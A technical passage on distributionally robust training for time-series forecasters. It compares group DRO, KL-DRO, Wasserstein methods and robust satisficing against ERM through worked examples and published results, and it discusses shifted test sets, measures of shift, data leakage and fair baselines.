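A smaller ambiguity set raises in-distribution error much less. Suppose the set allows B's share to rise only to a limit s of at most 50 per cent. B is then the harder regime at the solution, so the worst case is a share of exactly s and the robust coefficient is 0.9 − 0.4s. In-distribution error rises by 0.16(s − 0.1)².

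| Largest share of B in the set | Coefficient | In-distribution cost | Shift gain if B's share is 20% | Shift gain if it is 30% | Shift gain if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (ERM) | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0048 | 0.0112 |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0192 |
| 50% (same solution as group DRO) | 0.70 | 0.0256 | −0.0128 | 0 | 0.0256 |

The robust forecaster beats the standard one when B's actual share is closer to s than to its training share of 10 per cent. Group DRO can therefore do worse than ERM even when a shift occurs, if the shift is smaller than the one the designer prepared for. The negative entry in the last row is an example of this, in which B becomes twice as common.

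### When the hardest regime is only noisier

When the two regimes had equal noise, it made sense to put extra effort into regime B. If the variance of B's noise increases by 0.3, ERM still selects 0.86, because the extra noise raises B's loss by the same amount whatever the coefficient. But group DRO compares total losses, and B's total is now larger than A's for every coefficient between 0.5 and 0.9, so it selects 0.5, the best coefficient for B alone.

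The average excess error on unshifted data rises to 0.9 × 0.16, or 0.144, ten times that of ERM. Moving the coefficient from 0.70 to 0.50 lowers B's error by 0.04 and raises A's by 0.12. As with the unpredictable factories, group DRO is responding to noise that no coefficient can reduce. It would now beat ERM only if B made up more than 55 per cent of the test data.

If the extra noise is in regime A instead, group DRO selects 0.9. B's excess error is then 0.16, compared with 0.1296 under ERM, so the robust method protects the rarer regime less than ordinary training does. KL-DRO has the same problem, which is hard to avoid in real series because volatile periods are often also unpredictable.

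The usual reply is to minimise regret, meaning the loss in each regime above the lowest loss achievable there. With L_g* as the lowest achievable loss in regime g, the objective becomes

minimise over w: max over g of [L_g(w) − L_g*]

The subtraction removes the noise, so the solution returns to 0.70 and the added error to 0.0256. L_g* is unknown, but an analyst could estimate it by training a separate forecaster on each regime and measuring its error. However, regime B has few windows, and a flexible model fitted to them will have a training error well below what is achievable on new data. B's regret then looks larger than it is, and the forecaster shifts towards B again. Error on held-out windows would give a fairer but noisy estimate.

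Regret matters when choosing the parameters but doesn't affect the comparison between two trained models. The lowest achievable loss on any one test set is the same for both models, so subtracting it doesn't change how much higher the robust model's loss is on unshifted data or how much lower it is on shifted data.

### Why a small budget can be cheap

In the two-regime table, the first step away from ERM, from 0.86 to 0.82, reduces the gap between the errors in the two regimes by a quarter, from 0.128 to 0.096. It raises the average error by one sixteenth of the increase needed to make the two errors equal. The same pattern holds much more generally, and the variance of the loss explains it.

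Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derived an expansion for the worst case in a small KL set. If the loss has mean M and variance V under the nominal distribution, and the budget is ε, then

worst-case expected loss = M + √(2εV) + (κ/3V) ε + smaller terms

where κ is the third central moment of the loss, which is positive when a few losses are much larger than the rest. The result requires that the loss is not constant and that its tails are light enough, which excludes the heavy-tailed losses that Hu and Hong identified.

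To first order, KL-DRO minimises the mean loss plus √(2ε) times the standard deviation of the losses. In the hot-days example, forecaster A has a mean loss of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 2.4, and forecaster B has a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Under this approximation, A and B score equally when √(2ε) is 0.3/2.1, which gives a budget ε of 0.010 nats. The exact calculation gives 0.009 nats.

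*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that the link to the standard deviation holds for every sufficiently smooth divergence in the same family as KL. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) treats the robust objective as a practical way to penalise variance. Adding the standard deviation directly can make a convex problem non-convex, whereas the worst case of a convex loss is always convex.

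Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, analysed how DRO affects performance on new data from the same distribution. They use DRO with a divergence penalty, and their robustness parameter δ is the reciprocal of the temperature in KL-DRO. For small δ, the variance of the out-of-sample loss falls in proportion to δ, while the average loss rises only in proportion to δ². ERM minimises the average loss, so the slope of the average is zero at the ERM solution and a small move away from it barely changes the average. The variance generally has a nonzero slope there, so the same move reduces it more noticeably.

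For a KL set with a fixed budget ε, robust training moves the solution away from the error-minimising one by a distance proportional to √ε. The reduction in variance is therefore proportional to √ε, and the increase in average loss is proportional to ε. Halving the budget halves the increase in average loss but keeps about 70 per cent of the reduction in variance.

Two examples in the paper show how much robustness can change the average and variance of performance, though neither is a forecasting problem. In the first, Gotoh and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 569 breast cancer records and estimated its out-of-sample performance by resampling the data. Setting δ to 0.2 improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1 per cent and reduced its variance by 33 per cent. In the second, they chose a portfolio of ten assets using only 50 months of returns. Every positive δ reduced the investor's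 average utility, but δ = 3 reduced it by only 0.07 per cent and cut the variance by 42 per cent.

Gotoh and colleagues show that the improvement in the first example disappears as the amount of data grows, and the portfolio example shows that scarce data do not guarantee it. They conclude that an analyst who sets δ by average validation performance alone would choose zero for the portfolio, and so give up a large reduction in variance for almost no gain in average performance. They recommend plotting the mean against the variance for a range of δ and choosing from the curve. Setting the size of the ambiguity set by a conventional confidence level, such as 95 per cent, gave very conservative portfolios.

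There are three limits on applying this result to neural forecasters. The theory assumes independent data, which overlapping windows are not, and a smooth objective with a single optimum, which neural networks do not have. It also covers only small δ, and in the experiments the average loss rose faster and the variance fell more slowly as δ increased. Finally, lower variance makes the average loss less sensitive to a change in the mix of windows, but this helps only if the future mix contains more of the windows that ERM forecasts badly.

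### Bounds on the error after a shift

Besides their bounds for ERM and Wasserstein DRO, Li and colleagues derive one for a third method, robust satisficing, which starts from an acceptable loss instead of a set of distributions. The analyst first chooses a target T, equal to ERM's average training loss plus a tolerance c. The method then solves

minimise k over w and k ≥ 0, subject to E_P[f(w, z)] ≤ T + k d(P, P₀) for every distribution P

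where d is the Wasserstein distance. The number k, called the fragility, limits how fast the expected loss can rise above the target as the data move away from the training distribution. Since the constraint also applies to P₀ itself, the average training loss cannot exceed T. The tolerance c is therefore a cap on the cost on the training data, which the analyst sets in advance. DRO has no such setting, and its cost becomes known only after training.

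All three bounds limit how far a model's error in the new environment can exceed that of the best model for that environment. Let D be the distance between the two environments, and let L be the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a window changes. The bounds differ mainly in two terms.

| Method | Term for the shift | Penalty for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | L × D | None |
| DRO with radius r | L × the part of D outside the ambiguity set | Worst-case rise, within radius r, in the loss of the best model for the training environment |
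| Robust satisficing with tolerance c | k × D, where k is at most L | c |

Each bound also contains the difference between the lowest achievable losses in the two environments and a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n. With no shift, the bounds differ only in their penalties, and ERM has the lowest bound. With a shift, DRO's bound is lower than ERM's only if its penalty is smaller than the amount by which DRO reduces the shift term.

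In an example from the paper, the penalty in DRO's bound is larger than the error DRO actually adds. The loss is |1 − wz|, with w between 0 and 1, and every training observation has z = 1. ERM selects w = 1 and has no training loss. For any radius r below 1, DRO also selects w = 1, so its error equals ERM's before and after every shift, but its bound includes a penalty of r. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.2 selects w = 0.8, which gives an in-distribution loss of 0.2. If z moves to 2, its loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for the other two methods, a shift gain of 0.4. If z moves to 0.5 instead, its loss is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the other two.

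The direction of the shift therefore matters as well as its size. Li and colleagues compare the bounds when the analyst has only partial information about the shift. The comparison favours DRO when the analyst knows the size but not the direction, because the radius can be set to that size. It can favour robust satisficing, which limits the damage from a shift of any size, when the analyst knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

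Their simulations, in which a retailer stocks two products before demand is known, broadly agree. When the size of the shift was known and 500 directions were drawn at random, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than ERM. When the direction was known, the result depended on which product's demand rose. Both robust methods ordered more of the product whose shortages cost more. When demand rose mainly for the other product, greatly overestimating the shift made both methods do worse than ERM.

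### Measured costs in forecasting

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives an early side-by-side comparison of errors on clean and altered data. Its randomised training method multiplies every value in the training data by a random factor with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, then minimises the usual loss. Its randomised smoothing method leaves training unchanged, but adds noise to many copies of the lookback when the model is in use and combines the resulting forecasts. Neither method is DRO, because neither contains a worst-case training step.

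Yoon and colleagues trained DeepAR, a neural network that outputs a probability distribution for each future value, ten times on each dataset. They measured the error of its point forecasts by normalised deviation, which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. For the altered test, an algorithm searched for the change to the lookback that would most disturb the forecast at one chosen step, within a limit on the overall size of the relative changes. At a limit of 0.6, it could change one past value by 60 per cent or 36 values by 10 per cent each.

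The table compares the standard forecaster with the one trained by randomised training, at the first and last steps of the horizon. The errors under attack are for the limit of 0.6.

| Dataset and step | Clean error, standard | Clean error, randomised | In-distribution cost | Attacked error, standard | Attacked error, randomised | Shift gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates, first | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.178 | 0.064 | 0.114 |
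| Exchange rates, last | 0.036 | 0.022 | −0.014 | 0.164 | 0.035 | 0.129 |
| M4 daily series, first | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.254 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
| M4 daily series, last | 0.062 | 0.056 | −0.006 | 0.247 | 0.084 | 0.163 |
| Road traffic, first | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.003 | 0.467 | 0.359 | 0.108 |
| Road traffic, last | 0.183 | 0.179 | −0.004 | 0.309 | 0.279 | 0.030 |
| Electricity, first | 0.071 | 0.069 | −0.002 | 0.472 | 0.239 | 0.233 |
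| Electricity, last | 0.093 | 0.086 | −0.007 | 0.259 | 0.208 | 0.051 |

Randomised training can reduce or improve in-distribution accuracy, depending on the forecast horizon. At the first step, it made clean forecasts worse on three of the four datasets, and by more than half on exchange rates. At the last step, it improved forecasts on all four. This is probably because the next value depends closely on the latest one, and training with noise makes the network rely less on the latest value. Forecasts further ahead depend less on any single value and benefit from the regularisation.

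Averaging over the forecast horizon hides the higher error at the first step. Yoon and colleagues also report clean errors over all steps for three of the datasets, and randomised training had the lower error on each: 0.018 against 0.024 for exchange rates, 0.127 against 0.131 for traffic and 0.067 against 0.075 for electricity. These differences are only about twice their standard errors, whereas the increases in error at the first step on exchange rates and the M4 series are much clearer. A user who needs the next day's exchange rate would get a less accurate forecast from randomised training, despite its lower average error.

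Smoothing raised the clean error on the first step of the traffic data from 0.146 to 0.196, or by about a third. The smoothed forecaster was still less accurate than the standard one under a weak attack with a limit of 0.2, but more accurate at 0.4. Randomised training lost its advantage under the strongest attack, which had a limit of 1.4. Its error at the last step of the M4 series was then 0.493, compared with 0.442 for the standard forecaster.

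These gains under shift were also measured using an attack that alters the lookback but not the true future values. Such an attack resembles faulty or manipulated readings more than a change in the series itself, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of performance in a new year or region.

Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024), in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, studied protection against large errors at particular steps of the horizon. Their method minimises the average loss while requiring the expected loss at each step i to stay below a bound bᵢ. During training, a multiplier for each step rises while the step's loss is above its bound, which gives that step more weight. The method reweights steps within the horizon, whereas KL-DRO reweights whole windows. It is also milder than minimising the loss at the worst step, because steps that meet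 their bounds receive no extra weight.

Hounie and colleagues compared constrained training with ERM across 288 combinations of eight neural architectures, nine datasets and four horizons. On average, the constraints reduced the spread of the error across forecast steps by 3.47 per cent and the test MSE by 4.47 per cent. A constraint cannot lower the minimum of the average training loss, so the lower MSE must come from better generalisation, easier optimisation or the selection of results. Selection probably contributed, because they reported the best of six constraint levels for each combination but kept the standard forecasters at their published configurations.

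On electricity data with a 96-step horizon, the Nonstationary Transformer trained with ERM had an MSE of 0.178 and a standard deviation across steps of 0.017. Applying the same error bound to every step reduced the standard deviation to 0.014 but raised the MSE by about 2 per cent, to 0.182. Bounds that loosened with the distance of the forecast improved on ERM in both measures, with a standard deviation of 0.016 and an MSE of 0.170. For another architecture, Pyraformer, both kinds of bound reduced the MSE and the standard deviation at this horizon. Whether a constraint raises the average error therefore depends on whether it suits the problem. Errors normally grow with the horizon, and a constant bound requires accuracy at distant steps that the data may not allow, much as group DRO does with a noisy regime.

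Hounie and colleagues split each series by date, using the first 70 per cent for training, the next 10 per cent for validation and the last 20 per cent for testing. The test windows come from a later period than the training windows, so they may contain some shift. The 4.47 per cent reduction in MSE may therefore combine a loss of accuracy on unshifted data with a gain on shifted data.

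## Building shifted test sets and measuring the shift

A chronological split like that of Hounie and colleagues tests a forecaster on a later period, but doesn't show whether or how the data changed. To interpret a shift gain, a reader needs to know the kind and size of shift in the test set. Researchers take shifted data from later periods or other places, alter real windows, or simulate series from known equations. Each source suits some training methods better than others, so the choice of test set can determine which forecaster looks more robust.

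### Later periods and other places

A test set from a later period is the most realistic, because deployed forecasters always predict the future. It contains whatever has changed since the training period, usually temporal shift and concept drift in unknown proportions. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, object that such tests are purely observational. An analyst can measure a model's error in a year with a severe heatwave, but cannot rerun the year with a milder one. If the change is gradual, a later test period favours training that gives recent data more weight. If it is mainly a change in level, the test favours models that rescale each window by its own mean and spread.

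Periods also differ in how hard they are to forecast. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested two pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on three road-traffic datasets without further training. On every dataset, errors were 28 to 55 per cent lower outside peak hours than during them. Because a shifted distribution can be easier to forecast, a change in one model's error between two test sets reflects both the shift and the difficulty of the data. The shift gain compares two models on the same windows, so a general change in difficulty affects both.

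Test data can come from another place, such as the other electricity regions in Wen and Yang's carbon-intensity tests, without coming from a different period. But climate, customers and measuring equipment may all differ at once, and the result can depend on where the boundary between places is drawn. Bishi and colleagues grouped road sensors into five clusters by location and held one out. In Los Angeles, errors were about 20 per cent higher on the held-out sensors than on the others. In San Diego they were about 26 per cent lower, but with a different number of clusters they were higher. Tests on new places favour group DRO with places as the groups, provided that the new place resembles a mixture of the old ones.

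Researchers can gain some control over the shift by choosing how to split existing data. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the paths of moving objects, scores each example on a chosen characteristic and withholds one extreme for testing. All the examples still have the same format and quality. Similarly, an electricity forecaster could train on days below 30 degrees and test on hotter ones, although hot days also differ in season and holidays. Such a test puts KL-DRO at a disadvantage because the training data contain no hot days to reweight.

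### Altering real windows

Researchers usually alter test sets by adding random noise, removing values or making adversarial changes. They can then control the size of the shift directly, but each alteration favours models trained on something similar. For example, a test that multiplies values by random factors is close to in-distribution for a model from Yoon and colleagues' randomised training, but not for the standard forecaster. Adversarially trained models have the same advantage in an adversarial test. An augmentation control would show how much of the gain comes from familiarity with the alteration.

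Independent noise also imitates most real events poorly because, as Zhao, Xu and Xue point out, it has no onset, peak or decay. They propose labelling each test window with a named scenario, the formula used to alter it and a difficulty level. A demand surge, for example, would have a stated size and duration.

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TEFL*, used a more structured alteration. Their method adds a correction to each forecast, which a small network computes from the model's recent errors. To test it under drift, they used ETTm1 and ETTm2, which contain readings from electricity transformers every 15 minutes, and Weather, which contains meteorological readings every ten minutes. They normalised each series and then added

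4(t − 0.5L)/L

to every value after the midpoint, where t is the time step and L is the length of the series. The addition grows from 0 at the midpoint to 2 standard deviations at the end. If the test set is the last 20 per cent of the series, its values are between 1.2 and 2.0 standard deviations too high.

Huang and colleagues then trained five neural forecasters on the altered data, with and without the correction. The table gives their average errors.

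| Dataset | MSE with drift, standard training | MSE with drift, TEFL | Reduction with drift | Reduction on original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0.568 | 0.476 | 16.2% | 6.3% |
| ETTm2 | 0.360 | 0.280 | 22.2% | 9.1% |
| Weather | 0.458 | 0.340 | 25.7% | 6.0% |

This drift is almost a pure change of level. The Weather series covers one year and has about 52,700 steps, so the drift adds only 0.015 standard deviations over a window of 192 steps. The lookback and the horizon therefore rise almost equally. Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN), which subtracts the lookback's mean before forecasting and adds it back afterwards, would remove nearly all of the shift, but Huang and colleagues switched it off for these experiments. The larger improvement under drift may therefore be partly due to the missing normalisation, and a robust forecaster that did best on this test might still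 perform worse than a standard one with RevIN.

The training set also contains the beginning of the drift. With 70 per cent of the series used for training, the last training values are 0.8 standard deviations too high. KL-DRO could give these late windows more weight, but none of them has as much drift as the test set.

A second *TEFL* experiment adds 30 evenly spaced shocks that each start at 3 standard deviations and fade over about 192 steps. The shocks occur throughout the training, validation and test data, so the experiment tests harder in-distribution forecasting rather than shift. TTFBench, a benchmark used in *DBCM* (2026), instead adds trends, seasonal cycles, regime changes and noise only to the test data.

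### Simulating the series

*Noise Titration* (Wang, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks make claims of robustness hard to falsify. A benchmark series records only one history. Poor performance on it could come from a change in the underlying process, a faulty sensor or an accident of training, while good performance could mean only that the period's changes happened to suit the model. Either result can be reconciled with the claim that the model handles changing data, because nobody specified the change in advance.

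Simulation lets a researcher specify the change directly. Wang generates series from equations such as the double well, in which a value fluctuates around one of two levels and occasionally jumps to the other. The benchmark then adds independent Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation σ. For an otherwise deterministic series, the correct forecast is a normal distribution with the noiseless value as its mean and σ² as its variance. A researcher can therefore compare a model's predicted uncertainty with the true uncertainty, and raise σ until the model fails.

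The table shows how often the true value fell inside the forecast intervals of Fern, Wang's own model, on the double well.

| Added noise σ | Inside the 50% interval | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 52.1% | 90.6% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 14.3% | 33.8% |

Fern's intervals are about right up to a noise level of 0.25 and far too narrow from 1 upwards. Anyone can check this by simulating the system again. The comparison between models has the usual bias towards those trained on noise, because Fern trains on the noisy series and the pretrained Chronos models do not.

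Even a controlled test needs careful interpretation. On the chaotic Rössler system, the MSE of Chronos-Bolt fell from 107.7 without noise to 24.7 at a noise level of 1. Wang suggests that the noise accidentally moved the target closer to the forecast, but independent noise in the target raises the expected squared error of any fixed forecast by σ². The improvement must have come from noise in the lookback, which changed the forecasts, or from chance, which can't be ruled out because the Chronos results use a single simulated series with one draw of noise.

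Wang's benchmark also includes shocks that change the equations' parameters. Each shock occurs after 35 per cent of the series, and the first 70 per cent is used for training. Apart from the few windows that straddle the shock, post-shock windows therefore make up half of the training set and all of the test set, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A KL set of that size includes the test distribution, but ERM trained only on recent data would fit the post-shock regime without a worst-case step. In a simulation, researchers can set the type, size and timing of a shift, but it may not resemble shifts in real series. Simulation also favours models whose structure suits the chosen equations.

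### Measuring the distance between datasets

A common measure of shift is the Wasserstein-1 distance. Like the squared version in robust training, it measures the least movement that turns one distribution into another, but without squaring the distances. For distributions μ and ν of single values, it is

W₁(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ |F_μ⁻¹(u) − F_ν⁻¹(u)| du

where F_μ⁻¹(u) is the value below which a share u of μ lies. For two samples of equal size, this means sorting both, pairing the values in order and averaging the absolute differences.

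Suppose demand is 34, 30, 50 and 38 gigawatts in four training hours, and 36, 55, 33 and 44 in four test hours. Sorted, the samples are 30, 34, 38, 50 and 33, 36, 44, 55. They differ by 3, 2, 6 and 5, so the distance is the average, 4 gigawatts. This equals the difference between the means because every value in the sorted list rose. If the test values were 26, 34, 38 and 54, the means would be equal, but the distance would be 2 gigawatts because the spread increased.

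The distance between values ignores their order in time, so it can miss concept drift entirely. The two datasets below each contain two windows. Each window has one past value and one future value, both given as deviations from average demand.

| Window | Dataset A (past, future) | Dataset B (past, future) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| 2 | −1, −1 | −1, +1 |

Both datasets contain the same past values and the same future values, so the Wasserstein distance between their values is zero. In dataset A, the next value always equals the last one, and a forecaster that learns this rule has no error. On dataset B, the same forecaster is off by 2 every time, which gives an MSE of 4. Always forecasting the average would give an MSE of 1.

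Measuring the distance between whole windows would detect the change. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) defines the Wasserstein distance this way, on inputs and targets together. Each window is then a single point, and every point in dataset A is 2 units from the nearest point in dataset B, so the distance is 2. But real windows can have 192 values or more. In that many dimensions, the estimated distance is unreliable and can be large even between two samples from the same distribution.

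For this reason, most reported distances compare only values. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an average Wasserstein distance of 15.20 between ETTh1 and ETTh2, which contain data from two transformer stations, and treats the pair as a test of covariate shift. The distance shows that the values differ, but covariate shift also requires the relation between past and future to be the same at both stations, which the distance does not measure.

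A large distance can also be harmless. If every value in a series rises by b, the Wasserstein distance is |b|. But a forecaster that normalises each window raises its forecasts by b too, so its error stays the same. In Bishi and colleagues' nine comparisons, the distance did not predict which shifts raised the error of such models. Of the three San Diego shifts, the weekends were closest to the reference data, yet only there did the errors rise, by 29 per cent for Chronos-2 and 8 per cent for TimesFM. Nine comparisons, all from road traffic, cannot rule out a relation in other data.

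A more direct measure is how much a model's error increases because it wasn't trained on the new conditions. Bishi and colleagues trained Graph WaveNet, a traffic forecaster, on two San Diego samples of equal size. Its MAE on weekend windows was 15.35 vehicles per 15 minutes after training on a random sample that included weekends, and 29.27 after training on weekdays only. The architecture and test windows were also the same, so the error nearly doubled because the training data lacked weekends, not because weekends are harder to forecast.

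### An unshifted set and several grades of shift

A model that beats another on shifted data may also beat it without the shift, as in the earlier regression experiment, and checking this requires an unshifted test set. On the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere, Fern's MSE 64 steps ahead was 4.48 after a parameter shock, compared with 46.9 for Chronos-2. Fern's lead was even larger without the shock, with an MSE of 1.34 against 54.9.

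The unshifted set should match the shifted one in everything except the shift, including the horizon and the treatment of missing values. Bishi and colleagues, for example, take both sets from the same test period. They also label a window as weekend only if every step of its horizon falls on a weekend, so no window mixes the two regimes.

Several grades of shift are necessary because a robust model may lose under a small shift and win under a large one, as group DRO did in the two-regime example. But not every kind of grading adds information. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, show that a fixed model's error changes linearly with the share of shifted windows in the test set. If its error is E₀ on unshifted windows and E₁ on shifted ones, a test set with a share λ of shifted windows gives

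(1 − λ)E₀ + λE₁

The difference between two models is linear too, so their errors on the two pure sets determine the result for every mixture.

Each severity of shift needs a separate test. If the level rises by b and an unbiased forecaster does not adjust, its MSE increases by b², so doubling the rise quadruples that increase. The ranking of two models can also reverse, as when randomised training lost its advantage under Yoon and colleagues' strongest attack.

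Results should also be reported separately for each regime, because averages can hide large failures. In one of Nie and colleagues' retail sales experiments, a decision-tree model trained on absolute error underestimated sales by 8.8 per cent overall, but by 68.5 per cent for products with highly variable sales.

### Leaks between training and test data

Overlapping windows leak information when a researcher cuts them before dividing the data at random. With 96 past and 96 future hours, a test window may have a neighbour in the training set containing 95 of the 96 values to be forecast. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of cutting windows before the split on 1,462 days of temperature readings. In ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, the leak reduced the root mean squared error from 2.89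 to 2.30 in the worst case. With a single chronological split, the effect was typically below 5 per cent, probably because windows overlap at fewer boundaries.

The remedy is to split the series before cutting it into windows. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, recommends chronological order and, in some settings, a gap between the training and test periods. No training window should extend into the hours that the model is tested on forecasting. The lookback of a test window may include training data, because those values would be available in practice.

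Leakage can distort the comparison between models as well as their measured errors. A standard forecaster that fits its training windows closely probably benefits more from near-copies of those windows in the test set than a more regularised robust forecaster does. This would make the robust forecaster's loss of in-distribution accuracy look larger than it is.

Scaling can also leak information from the test data. Suppose the training data have a mean of 40, the test data have a mean of 50, and both have a standard deviation of 5. Scaling with the training statistics puts the test mean 2 standard deviations above the training mean. If the test data are a fifth of the total and the researcher scales with statistics from all the data, the standard deviation is 6.4 and the gap shrinks to 1.6 standard deviations. Scaling each set by its own statistics removes the gap. *Model validation in machine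 learning* (2026) recommends estimating these statistics on the training data and applying them unchanged to the test data. RevIN does not break this rule, because it computes its statistics only from the lookback of each window.

A split by year can leak future information even when the training and test years don't overlap. A model trained on 2023 and 2024 and tested on 2022 has learned from developments that nobody could have known about in 2022. The test can still measure how well the model transfers to a different year, but not how well it would have forecast 2022 at the time. If demand is growing, testing on an earlier year is also easier, because the model has to predict lower demand than it saw in training instead of record highs.

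Pretrained forecasters may already have been trained on the test data. Bishi and colleagues found two of their three traffic datasets in a public pretraining collection. Zhao, Xu and Xue recommend altering windows at test time, since a model trained on the original series will not have been trained on the altered version. Even without this overlap, a researcher who picks the budget with the lowest error on the shifted test set has used that set for training, so the error on it no longer measures performance on an unknown shift.

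## Giving the standard forecaster an equal chance

A robust forecaster can beat a standard one for reasons unrelated to worst-case training, such as longer training or a better learning rate. To isolate the effect of the objective, a researcher has to give the standard forecaster the same advantages.

### What has to match

The robust and standard forecasters need the same architecture. If the robust forecaster uses a new network and the standard one uses an older network, a lower error may show only that the new network is better.

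The standard and robust models also need the same input normalisation. If only the robust model uses RevIN, a researcher could credit DRO with an improvement that comes from subtracting a mean. Using RevIN only in the standard model could make DRO look useless against level shifts even where it helps.

Starting weights matter because some robust methods fine-tune a forecaster that ERM has already trained. The robust model then gets all of the baseline's training plus additional updates, and may be better only because of those updates. A fair baseline continues training by ERM from the same point. If both models start from random weights, they should use the same random seeds so that a lucky start does not decide the result.

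A standard forecaster that stops training too early, or continues until it overfits, has a needlessly high error. This makes the robust forecaster's extra in-distribution error look too small and its gain under shift look too large. Both models should therefore have the same maximum number of updates and the same stopping rule. Their computing time can still differ. In the earlier electricity experiments, the Wasserstein method took about 20 times as long to train as the standard forecaster. The same computing time would be enough to train about 20 standard forecasters and average their predictions, which may be the more relevant alternative in practice.

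The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, should be chosen by the same search for both models, but the values can differ. In the earlier KL-DRO example with four windows, the hardest window has about two and a half times its usual weight in the gradient, so a rate that suits ERM may be too high for DRO. Reusing one model's rate for the other can make the second objective look worse than it is. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that the learning rate was the most important of its models' settings on every benchmark, with 24 to 32 per cent of the total importance.

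The baseline's weight decay must be tuned with the same care, because otherwise a gain from ordinary regularisation can be mistaken for a gain from DRO.

Methods that generate windows can also give the robust model more data than the baseline, and newer data. If the robust model trains on 10,000 real windows and 10,000 synthetic ones, and the baseline on the real ones alone, the extra data could explain the result. GAS-DRO also generates a new dataset after each inner loop, whereas a control with one fixed synthetic dataset repeats the same windows and may overfit to them. If it does, the worst-case search will look more valuable than it is. The control should receive new samples as often as the robust model does, from a generative model that has not been tuned against the forecaster.

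The last requirement is equal effort in tuning. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) lists unequal tuning among the persistent flaws of published comparisons, because it confuses luck in the search with the merit of the model. Even an equal number of trials can be unfair if the number is small. Suppose 10 per cent of random settings work well for the standard forecaster, but only 2.5 per cent for the robust one, because it also needs a suitable robustness budget. With 20 trials each, the standard forecaster has an 88 per cent chance of finding a good setting, and the robust one has a 40 per cent chance. With five trials each, the chances fall to 41 and 12 per cent.

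*Moment Alignment* (2025), a study of image classification, searched five settings instead of the recommended 20, and calls the comparison fair because every method had the same limit. But in the example above, going from 20 settings to five lowers the robust method's chance of success from a little under half of the standard method's chance to less than a third of it.

### Baselines for simpler explanations

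Each baseline in the table tests one explanation for a robust forecaster's lead other than worst-case training.

| Baseline | Difference from plain ERM | Explanation it rules out if the robust model still wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ERM | None | The test set is easy |
| ERM with longer training | As many updates as the robust model | Extra training |
| ERM with tuned weight decay | A penalty chosen on validation data | Ordinary regularisation |
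| Recency-weighted ERM | More weight on recent windows | Adaptation to gradual change |
| Augmentation control | The same kind and amount of synthetic data | More or more varied data |

These baselines work best in combination. A robust model might beat one forecaster trained for longer and another with tuned weight decay, yet lose to a forecaster that has both.

Extra training can account for most of a method's apparent benefit. In *Adaptive Sampling for Probabilistic Forecasting under Distribution Shift*, Masserano, Rangapuram and colleagues (2022) first trained DeepAR on windows drawn evenly from the past. They then retrained its second layer on windows from the periods most useful for forecasting the latest data. This reduced the error of the predicted distributions by an average of 8.4 per cent over five datasets. Retraining the same layer on evenly drawn windows reduced it by 6.7 per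 cent, so about four fifths of the improvement did not depend on the new sampling method. On taxi data, even sampling did better, with an error of 0.278 against 0.286 for adaptive sampling. Although adaptive sampling is not DRO, a robust method that fine-tunes a trained forecaster needs the same control.

Tuned weight decay matters most when data are scarce, as in Blanchet and colleagues' regression, where a cross-validated penalty matched the robust method.

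Recency-weighted ERM is a baseline for gradual shifts. Jeong and colleagues derive suitable weights from a model in which many small, unpredictable changes alter the distribution in each period. The model divides the possible data into m small regions. In each period t, it multiplies the probability of each region by a random factor Wᵗ with an average of 1, and the factors for nearby periods can be correlated. If T + 1 is the period to be forecast and βₖ is the total weight on data from k periods earlier, the best weights solve

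minimise over β: E[(Wᵀ⁺¹ − Σ βₖ Wᵀ⁺¹⁻ᵏ)²] + Σ βₖ² m/nₖ

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and nₖ is the number of observations from that earlier period. The first term measures how much the weighted past differs from the next period. The second measures sampling error, which falls as the weight spreads over more data.

For example, suppose there are two past periods of equal size, and the factors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between adjacent periods and 0.64 between periods two apart. With unlimited data, the best weight on the latest period is 90 per cent. It falls to 77 per cent if m/n is 0.1 and to 57 per cent if m/n is 1. As the data become scarcer, it approaches 50 per cent, the weight ordinary ERM uses.

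The random factors are not observable, so Jeong and colleagues estimate the weights in one of two ways. They either cross-validate a mixture of equal weights, extra weight on the latest period and exponentially decaying weights, or they find the weights with which past averages of chosen features best predict the next period's averages.

They used the second approach to forecast the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices from 2006 to 2012, a period that includes the financial crisis. A linear model with these weights had significantly lower errors than one with equal weights, whether the equal-weight model was trained on a long window or only the last ten weeks. But it did not do significantly better than one with exponential weights and a tuned half-life (p = 0.57). Exponential weighting is therefore probably enough for a baseline.

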